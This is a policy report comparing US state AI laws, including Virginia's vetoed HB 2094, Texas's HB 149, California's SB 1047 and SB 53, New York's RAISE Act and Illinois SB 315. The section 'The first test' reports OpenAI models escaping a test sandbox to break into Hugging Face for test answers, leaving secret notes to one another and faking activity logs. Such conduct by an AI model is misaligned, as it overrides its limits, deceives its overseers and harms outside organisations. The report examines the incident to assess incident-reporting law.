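Chamber of Progress, a technology-industry coalition, estimated the cost of compliance at $290 million in a Cardinal News op-ed, *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (2025). Ogletree Deakins (2025), an employment law firm, cites unnamed industry analysts for a figure of nearly $30 million, about a tenth as much. The Virginia Institute for Public Policy (2025), which opposed the bill, predicted annual costs of $10,000 to $500,000 for a small business and over $10 million for a large corporation. According to the Washington Examiner, Chamber of Progress also valued Virginia's entire AI sector at $1.71 billion. Its compliance estimate is about 17% of that value, which is hard to believe unless the estimate includes the many ordinary businesses that use AI.

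Privacy advocates disliked the bill too. EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) welcomed the veto because the bill's loopholes would have made it "almost meaningless in practice." The bill had lost some of its natural supporters by narrowing the template, and it still had not gained the support of business.

### Youngkin's reasons

Youngkin's veto message is printed in full in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025). He argued mainly that the bill would slow job creation and investment, that existing laws already dealt with discrimination, privacy and libel, and that a "rigid framework" couldn't keep up with AI and would burden startups without legal departments most. He didn't cite any of the cost estimates or object, as Polis had in Colorado, to regulating discrimination regardless of intent.

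National politics probably also mattered. R Street's letter had quoted Vice President JD Vance's warning that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off." Youngkin wrote that the bill risked "stifling the AI industry as it is taking off." He was making the same argument in similar words, though that doesn't prove that Vance or R Street persuaded him.

Youngkin's point about small firms was fair, since even Colorado had partly exempted deployers with fewer than 50 employees. But a Virginia governor can send a bill back with amendments, and Youngkin did this with 160 bills that session. One of them, HB 1642, barred courts and parole officials from relying solely on an AI recommendation. He could have proposed a small-business exemption for HB 2094 in the same way, so his veto suggests he objected to the bill's whole approach.

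Youngkin's argument from existing law is weaker. HB 2094 counted only "unlawful" treatment or impact as discrimination, so it mostly relied on existing law to decide which outcomes were wrong. It added a duty to look for such outcomes, and Youngkin didn't say which existing law would require a company to do that. The House sustained his veto on April 2.

### A new governor in 2026

Democrats won full control of Virginia's government that November, and Abigail Spanberger succeeded Youngkin. Maldonado planned to bring back a version of HB 2094 limited to health care, according to Fisher Phillips' *Virginia Lawmaker Reveals Plan to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2025). The bill doesn't seem to have returned, even in that narrower form. Of 25 AI-related bills from the 2026 session in Legilist's *Artificial Intelligence Bills*, none has the same title as HB 2094 or a title that obviously suggests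 a successor. Maldonado's two bills on the list concern chatbots and AI in mental health care.

The obstacle was now the risk of losing federal money. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026) reports that Delegate Cliff Hayes, the Democrat who chaired the House technology committee, required that AI bills not conflict with the state's data-protection law, cost the state much, or endanger the broadband money. Hayes said over $800 million was at risk.

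The bill closest to HB 2094 was probably Senator Saddam Salim's, which would have made health insurers disclose how they use AI on claims and barred them from relying on it alone. Hayes's committee postponed it to 2027. According to Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026), Salim later called the executive order a "smoke screen" for legislators who were moving too slowly. Hayes told VPM News that many of the bills were premature and technically unsound, so the money wasn't the only reason.

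Virginia did enact a study of organizations that might independently verify AI systems. Williams Mullen's *General Assembly Hot Topic Bills* (2026) describes the study's purpose as preventing personal injury and property damage, which is closer to the aims of frontier-safety laws than to those of algorithmic-discrimination laws.

### What Texas removed

Giovanni Capriglione, the Republican chair of the Texas legislature's technology caucus, circulated a 41-page draft of the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* before the 2025 session, according to GovTech. The draft defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful "differential treatment or impact," as Colorado did. When Capriglione filed the bill as HB 1709, the definition no longer mentioned "impact" and referred only to "unlawful discrimination" under state or federal law, though it could still cover disparate impact wherever existing law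 did.

As filed, Capriglione's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* was in some ways stricter than Colorado's act. It would have required a deployer that knew its system broke the rules to suspend it immediately and, if the system had discriminated, to tell the people affected as well as the state. But the bill exempted small businesses and applied only to software that counted for more than any other factor in a decision.

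HB 149 replaced HB 1709 and kept little besides its title. The table compares HB 1709 with the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* as enacted.

| | HB 1709, as filed | HB 149, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems | The basis of most duties | No such category |
| Duty of reasonable care | Developers, distributors and deployers | None |
| Impact assessments | Yearly, and after substantial changes | None |
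| Notice that AI is in use | High-risk systems that interact with consumers | Government agencies and health-care providers |
| Explanation and appeal | Yes | None |
| Reports of discrimination | To the state and the people affected | None |
| Discrimination | Reasonable care to prevent it | Ban on AI developed or deployed with intent to discriminate unlawfully |
| Manipulation | Ban on harmful manipulation, by aim or effect | Ban on intentionally encouraging self-harm, violence or crime |
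| Social scoring | Ban for everyone | Ban for government only |
| Biometric identification | Ban for everyone | Limits on government, plus existing consent rules for businesses |
| Sexual content | Ban on AI capable of producing unlawful material | Ban based mainly on the maker's intent |
| Time to fix a violation | 30 days | 60 days |
| Fines per violation | $50,000–$100,000; up to $200,000 for prohibited uses | $10,000–$12,000 if curable; $80,000–$200,000 if not |
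| AI council | Could adopt rules | Advisory only |
| Local rules | No local rules on high-risk AI | No local rules on the use of any AI |

HB 149 also bans AI whose "sole intent" is to infringe constitutional rights. It keeps the regulatory sandbox, which lets a company test AI for up to 36 months without the usual licenses and exempts it from certain other rules. Participants must report every quarter, and the state can't waive the act's prohibitions for them.

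Only the attorney general can sue, and only after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The act lets him demand information about a system after a consumer complains through an online form, but he didn't have to post the form until September 1, 2026, eight months after the act took effect. A company is also not liable if it discovers the violation through testing or outside feedback.

The House passed HB 149 by 146–3, and the Senate passed it by 31–0. The House then accepted the Senate's changes by 121–17, and Governor Greg Abbott signed the act on June 22, 2025.

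The reasons for Texas's retreat are less certain than those for Virginia's veto because no veto message explains them. Capriglione circulated his draft before Trump returned to office. Moore & Van Allen's *A Red State Model for Comprehensive AI Laws* connects the final act to federal policy, including Trump's January 2025 order encouraging AI innovation. In a statement attached to the signed copy of the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), Abbott told state agencies to protect federal funding if Congress barred states from enforcing AI rules. Removing the duties on private companies also removed most of what businesses had fought in Virginia. Ackie, Flores and colleagues (2025) observe in *Texas Joins the Fray and Enacts AI Legislation* that most of the remaining burdens fall on government.

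The change to an intent standard meant the act didn't cover the problem legislators had heard about. According to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*, witnesses had warned that unchecked AI might "inadvertently" perpetuate bias.

### One hiring tool under both laws

Suppose an employer's screening tool rejects 60 of 200 white applicants (30%) and 120 of 200 Black applicants (60%), and nobody intended the difference. The selection rates are 70% and 40%, so the impact ratio is 0.57, well below the four-fifths threshold. The z-score is about 6, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

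Rejecting one group at twice the rate of another can still pass the four-fifths rule. If the lower rejection rate is r, the impact ratio is (1 − 2r)/(1 − r), which falls below 0.8 only when r is more than one-sixth. With rejection rates of 10% and 20%, the ratio is 0.89.

Under Virginia's bill, a tool that rejected applicants automatically would probably count as high-risk, but it wouldn't if a recruiter seriously considered each score. The vendor could also argue that the tool only prepared for a human assessment. It was slightly unclear whether the bill covered job applicants at all, because it protected "consumers" and defined that term to exclude people acting in an employment context. The law firm Ogletree Deakins nevertheless thought the bill potentially covered hiring, since its list of consequential decisions included "access to employment".

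If the bill did apply, the employer would have had to assess the risk of discrimination before using the tool, and could face a penalty if it didn't. If it completed the required paperwork, it would be presumed to have used reasonable care, and the attorney general would have to show that it had been careless. The attorney general would also have to show that the impact was unlawful, which it might not be if the employer had validated the tool. At $1,000 for each rejected Black applicant, the ordinary penalty would be at most $120,000. The applicants couldn't sue under the bill, and they wouldn't be entitled to an explanation if the tool had used only their own answers.

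The employer wins under Texas's law because the act bans deploying AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" and states that a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to demonstrate intent. The employer has no duty to calculate the rejection rates, so it may never learn about the gap.

Because of the words "by itself," the figures could still support a case alongside other evidence, such as an email asking the vendor for fewer Black candidates or a decision to add zip codes because they track race. But intent has to belong to a person, and with machine learning, several people make the relevant choices. The vendor's engineers may have trained the model only to predict which employees stay longest, and the employer may have bought it without knowing how it works. If the model learned a pattern that disadvantages Black applicants, perhaps no one intended that result. Keeping the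 tool after discovering the gap would look worse, but an employer can know about a disparity without intending it.

Under an intent standard, closing the gap in scores can be legally riskier for an employer than leaving it alone, because adding points to Black applicants' scores would mean deliberately treating people differently by race.

### Does the intent standard add anything?

Fisher Phillips' *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be Texas* argues that Texas law already prohibited intentional discrimination, so the act merely clarifies that using AI is no excuse. The act's text supports this view, since it bans only discrimination "in violation of state or federal law," which was already illegal.

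The counterargument is that HB 149 adds enforcement power. Civil-rights laws mainly bind employers, landlords and lenders, but HB 149 also covers developers, so the attorney general could pursue a vendor that sold a deliberately discriminatory tool. He wouldn't need a victim willing to sue, and a violation that can't be cured carries a fine of at least $80,000. An intent standard is also easier for companies to follow, because they don't have to guess which statistical gaps will make them liable.

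These additions help only in cases of deliberate discrimination, where a victim may already have a claim, so they do nothing about the hiring tool above. Rejected applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under other laws, because HB 149 limits its rule on intent to its own section. But they would have to find the evidence themselves, and Texas cities can no longer help by requiring audits of hiring software, as New York City does.

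## How did California go from vetoing SB 1047 to enacting SB 53?

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed SB 53 exactly one year later. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills, which concern catastrophic risks from frontier models. SB 1047 would have required developers to take precautions and exposed them to liability if they didn't, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to publish the precautions they have chosen.

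### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 applied to models that cost at least $100 million and took 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. It also covered companies that spent $10 million or more modifying such a model.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 staff analysis, *SB 53*, summarizes the duties SB 1047 would have imposed. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety and security protocol and a way to shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess the model's risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside audits. It couldn't have used or released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen these requirements.

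According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would also have sent their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. In the podcast interview *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), Wiener calls SB 1047 "a liability law." A company that skipped safety testing and then had a disaster could have been held liable. In this respect the bill resembled the Colorado AI Act, with its duty of reasonable care.

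### The fight over the bill

Wiener says he got the idea for SB 1047 at dinners with people from AI labs and startups, who worried that safety depended on the labs' non-binding pledges. He published an outline in 2023 and sent it to likely opponents, but few replied. The bill drew little debate for about three months after he introduced it in February 2024. Then several prominent X users attacked it, and the fight grew far larger than he had expected. He amended the bill in response, especially its treatment of open-source models and the shutdown requirement.

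The amendments didn't win over the industry. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that OpenAI opposed the bill. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organizations that registered opposition. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical," according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

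The bill's sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action. Wiener says that polls, some run jointly by supporters and opponents, showed nearly 80% support. One of his interviewers, Kevin Frazier, doubted that such polls mean much, because most people have no settled view on such a technical question. Wiener admits that both supporters and opponents described the bill as bigger than it was.

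### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's scope. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, without considering whether the system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

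In his veto message, Newsom came close to asking for a law based on how AI is used, like the discrimination bills. But SB 53 doesn't take that approach either. It has the same 10²⁶-operation threshold as SB 1047, and most of its duties apply only to companies with high revenue. If scope had been the decisive problem, Newsom would probably have vetoed SB 53 too. The bills differ much more in what they require companies to do, which suggests that SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement and liability mattered more to the outcome than Newsom implied.

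Newsom's other objection was about evidence. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe and accepted that the state might have to act alone, but he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. This gave Wiener a basis for a new bill.

### The working group

Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models that September. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. According to Wiener, two of the three had opposed SB 1047 and one was more sympathetic.

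The group published its final report on June 17, 2025. The report endorsed no bill but recommended an approach it called "trust, but verify," according to Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. Companies would decide how to manage the risks and disclose what they were doing, and others would check. The report found that evidence of some dangers had grown since its March draft, including the danger that AI could help novices build biological or chemical weapons.

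The report called for independent verification as well as disclosure, warning that "transparency alone is insufficient" and citing tobacco companies that had misled the public despite the available evidence. The legislature followed the advice on transparency much more closely than the advice on verification.

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 with only the two least controversial parts of SB 1047: whistleblower protections and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and startups. On July 9 he announced the main additions, which drew on the report.

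### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) sets the threshold for a frontier developer at 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The threshold for a large frontier developer is $500 million in revenue, including that of affiliates. Most of the law applies only to large frontier developers. The San Francisco Public Press identified five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

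A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework explains how the company decides whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous, what it does about the danger, and how it uses outside assessors. It also explains how the company responds to incidents and protects its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the company and remove its safety training. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

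When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report. A smaller developer's report contains little more than the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

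Some of the information goes only to the state. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The public can't obtain these reports through a records request. Starting in 2027, the office will give the legislature and governor an anonymized annual summary.

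SB 53 also bars frontier developers from punishing some employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway.

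Only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents get this protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces the narrow wording to late amendments. An engineer outside the safety team could still use California's general whistleblower law, but that law protects people who report illegal conduct, so she might have no protection if she reported a danger that broke no law.

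The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Even for a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty is for failing to publish or report, making misleading statements, or breaking the company's own framework. SB 53 creates no new liability for the harm itself, so the San Francisco Public Press's figure of $20,000 per life, which divides the maximum by 50 casualties, wrongly suggests that the law fines companies for disasters. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that skipped its transparency report would face no fine under it.

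### What came out on the way

SB 53 was strongest in July 2025. Legislators weakened it on August 29 and again on September 5, mostly to address opponents' objections, according to a September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

| | Summer 2025 drafts | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
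| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Models below 10²⁶ operations | Covered if a large developer made them | Mostly not covered |
| Ability to shut a model down | Developer must disclose whether it has one | No requirement |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
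| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury, or damage to money or property rights | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Model deceives its developer to evade controls | Reportable, except in tests designed to elicit this | Same, but only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees in safety roles |
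| Who can change which developers are covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on a state agency's advice |
| Local rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks | Allowed | Void if adopted since January 2025 |

The change to the casualty threshold was the only one that made the law broader. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, had asked Wiener at a hearing why the threshold should be as high as 100. Wiener's communications director later said, "We had to pick a number."

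It is hard to say who asked for each of the other changes. Wiener's office told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. When the paper asked who had made particular edits, the office said it couldn't answer.

### Votes and company positions

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 57–7 on September 12, and the Senate accepted the final text by 29–8 the next day. (FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists 59 votes in favor in what appears to be the Assembly vote.) The Senate had passed an earlier version 37–0 in May, but Wiener had not yet added any duty to publish safety plans or report incidents, so that vote doesn't show support for those requirements.

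Anthropic was the only large developer to support the bill publicly, and it gave Wiener's office technical help. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they already followed federal or international frameworks. The final law has a much narrower provision, under which the Office of Emergency Services may let companies meet an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's incident-reporting rules. Google took no public position. Meta started a super PAC, a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited amounts, to oppose AI regulation.

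Among the trade associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. Committee staff noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the September changes, so the final text may have faced somewhat less opposition than is listed here. A large coalition of civil-society, labor and AI safety groups supported the bill.

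### A law with no minimum standard

ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI regulation, calls SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a model for federal law. It mainly objects that the law sets no standard for how good a company's precautions must be. A company could comply by publishing a framework explaining that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant.

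When Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, asked Wiener whether a company could simply say it had no safety policy, Wiener said it could, but that it would have to say so publicly. He expected few or no companies to do it because of the "blowback."

Public embarrassment probably stops a leading lab from publishing an empty safety framework, but it is less likely to stop the lab from gradually weakening its commitments. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 allows this as long as the company publishes the change and a justification. The law may even encourage it slightly, because a company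 can pay a penalty for breaking a specific promise but not for making a vague one.

ARI also argues that a company that discovers a catastrophic risk in a model already in use has no duty to reduce it. This is true unless the company promised in its framework to act on such a risk, in which case it must keep the promise.

The case for SB 53 is that nobody knew enough in 2025 to write good standards. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a dilemma in which governments that act early may lock in bad rules and governments that wait may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence for better rules later. The report adds that the law lets government bodies verify what companies claim, but ARI's reading of the text is better. The state can review the reports it receives and sue over violations, but without the audits it has no regular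 way to find out whether a company follows its framework.

### The first test

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data, announced that someone had broken into its systems. Days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it hadn't released.

OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability with their usual safety filters off, in an environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet. The models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers, which they had apparently inferred might be there. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack but had not told them to attack another company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it to its own testing.

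METR and Redwood Research, two AI research nonprofits, later investigated and found that the models had been working as a large group of agents. About 1,200 of them found a message board where they left each other secret notes, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Pho. They also faked parts of their activity logs.

SB 53 had been in force for more than six months, but the state said OpenAI didn't have to report the incident. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold."

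The law's definition of a critical safety incident explains most of that answer. Loss of control is an obvious description of what happened, but it counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The provision on model weights didn't apply for the same reason. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only on the scale of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

Deception is a closer call because it is the only kind of incident that doesn't require harm to anyone. A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes tests designed to elicit deception. KQED writes that this expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Faking activity logs looks like an attempt to subvert monitoring, and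 Wiener's press release for the bill gave the example of a model that lies about its controls during routine testing.

The remaining question is whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk." The law doesn't define that phrase, and the company decides first whether it applies. Snow testified roughly two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings. A regulator could reasonably have answered either way. The office still defended its position in September, telling Pho that the law wasn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

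The July 2025 draft would probably have required a report of the incident. It made this kind of deception reportable even without a catastrophic risk, and it also covered loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property," which might describe what happened to Hugging Face. The state would then have been legally entitled to an account within 15 days of the incident's discovery. Instead, the public's information comes from Hugging Face, OpenAI, and investigators who worked on OpenAI's terms. The investigators examined only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to assess how well the company responded.

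This is a serious failure for a law whose main purpose is to generate evidence. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed incidents in which their models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. According to Pho, SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either.

### Would SB 1047 have helped?

Wiener's view seems to have hardened over the summer. In July he told KQED that SB 53 was still a strong law but that his work wasn't finished. By September he told Pho that the veto had been a mistake and that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, replied that the question ignored SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they didn't regret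 opposing it. Khanna still thought the federal government should regulate AI.

SB 1047's shutdown requirement might not have made much difference. OpenAI could have turned its models off at any time if it had known what they were doing, and Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Annual audits are a better argument for the bill, because an auditor might have asked how OpenAI isolated its tests and who was watching the logs. But an audit could easily have missed a software flaw that OpenAI didn't know about.

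### Amendments and proposals since the hack

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 and resisted SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation as well as after release. OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident covers conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise that company's confidential information. This would fit the Hugging Face hack well, but it might miss a model that escaped and did other kinds of damage.

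The legislature doesn't appear to have changed the definition of a critical safety incident so far. In September, Newsom signed a separate law on certifying independent organizations to review AI models and on regulating AI auditors, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order describes standards for the auditors but doesn't mention any duty for developers to hire one.

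The September 18 order told state agencies to develop new AI safety rules. It revived the idea of a "kill switch," which Newsom had rejected along with SB 1047, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that at an October hearing on SB 53, Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills in the next session. In a letter to Newsom that month, Anthropic had said that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks, which goes further than anything in SB 53.

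On November 18 the state published a report on next steps toward "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The report also proposes giving the state standby power to limit the use of AI to build more advanced AI, but advises against using that power yet. A campaign called AI Special Session wants the limit to start now and has asked Governor Newsom to call legislators back before he leaves office in January.

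In early December, Newsom said he was planning another order, which would let agencies prepare to carry out new AI safety laws before the legislature passed them (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). If legislators adopt mandatory standards, California will have returned to much of what Newsom vetoed in 2024.

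## How did New York and Illinois pass frontier-safety laws?

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53. Governor Hochul then rewrote New York's bill based on SB 53, removing most of the provisions that had made it stricter than California's law. In May 2026, Illinois legislators copied SB 53 and added the annual audit requirement that California had dropped.

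### What New York passed in June 2025

Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. When Bores introduced it, he wrote that AI labs should have a safety plan, let an outsider review it, disclose major security incidents, and not fire employees who flag risks. Amendments removed the outside review and the employee protections before the June vote, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

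The bill was still much stronger than SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm." Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or crimes an AI commits without meaningful human intervention. Developers also had to have appropriate safeguards and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The attorney general could demand a nearly unredacted copy of a developer's safety plan, ask a court to stop a violation, and seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

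The bill applied to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, whatever their revenue, so it could cover a startup with billions in venture capital and hardly any customers. It also included some models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs.

Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the attorney general would have "extraordinary discretion" to decide which risks were unreasonable. The bill doesn't define "unreasonable". Courts often apply similarly vague standards in familiar cases, such as those about careless driving, but they have almost no experience applying them to the release of AI models.

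### Hochul's rewrite

Hochul had until the end of the year to act, and the delay helped her. No state had a frontier-safety law in June, but by December California had passed one, so she could offer the sponsors a text that the largest developers would have to follow there anyway.

Governor Hochul first proposed replacing the whole bill with a nearly word-for-word copy of California's SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She treated this as her best offer, the sponsors rejected it, and the talks stalled. MultiState describes reports that she threatened to veto the bill if the legislature refused. The sponsors eventually accepted California's text as the base and negotiated additions to it.

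Hochul signed the June text unchanged on December 19, 2025. In an accompanying memorandum, she wrote that the text would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and that the legislature had agreed to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature finished passing the chapter amendment on March 11, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

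The June text was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, or about March 19. New York therefore seems to have formally banned unreasonably risky releases for about a week, until the amendment repealed the ban and postponed the law to January 1, 2027.

In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), Gounardes and Bores said that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill. They didn't itemize the spending, so it's hard to know what it achieved. Hochul also had her own reason to copy California, since matching laws are easier for companies to follow. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, thanked her for reducing the "patchwork" of state rules.

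### What the sponsors won back

The ban on risky releases was removed, and the maximum penalties fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company can still face a penalty for a dangerous release, but only if it breaks another rule, for example by releasing a model that its own frontier AI framework required it to hold back.

The sponsors' most visible gain was a shorter deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. New York gives developers 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start once a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it can't spend two weeks confirming the incident before telling the state.

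But the deadline matters only if the event counts as an incident, and New York copied California's narrow definition. The state would face the same problem California did when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026. The June text would probably have required OpenAI to report that attack. It covered critical failures of technical controls and a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user," if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone was hurt. The sponsors kept the June bill's deadline but lost its definition, which probably mattered more.

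They also changed some of California's wording. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" various risks, whereas California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. The new wording might help the attorney general challenge an empty framework, but it doesn't set a minimum standard for safety.

The new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, could matter more. The office can write rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting or publication requirements (New York State Senate, 2026). California gave its Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power. New York could therefore ask for more information about incidents without passing another law, although the office can't simply restore the ban on risky releases. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator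 for almost a decade and may want a similar role in AI.

Large developers will pay for the office through fees. They must also file a statement naming their main owners and contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. A company that doesn't file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for a business with revenue above $500 million.

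Gounardes told reporters that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country." That was a fair description of the text agreed in December 2025, which was modestly stronger than California's SB 53, leaving aside whistleblower protections. Bores made the narrower claim that New York had shown SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety," and Illinois soon provided better evidence for it.

### Does New York protect whistleblowers?

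The final law has no whistleblower section. The June text contained neither whistleblower protections nor annual audits because, as MultiState explains, legislators had already cut both from the bill. Some summaries incorrectly suggest that Hochul removed the whistleblower protections. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), for example, describes both provisions as parts of the law she originally signed.

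Bores's office said existing New York labor law already covered most, if not all, of the conduct in the whistleblower section. The final act preserves people's rights under other laws, but it doesn't require large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel, as California does. An engineer in New York may therefore have no way to raise a concern anonymously.

### Illinois SB 315

Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, both Democrats, led the Illinois bill. Edly-Allen filed the first amendment on May 11, 2026, the Senate passed the bill 52–5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110–0 on May 27, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. All five votes against the bill came from Republicans, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), but Republicans in both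 chambers also joined as sponsors.

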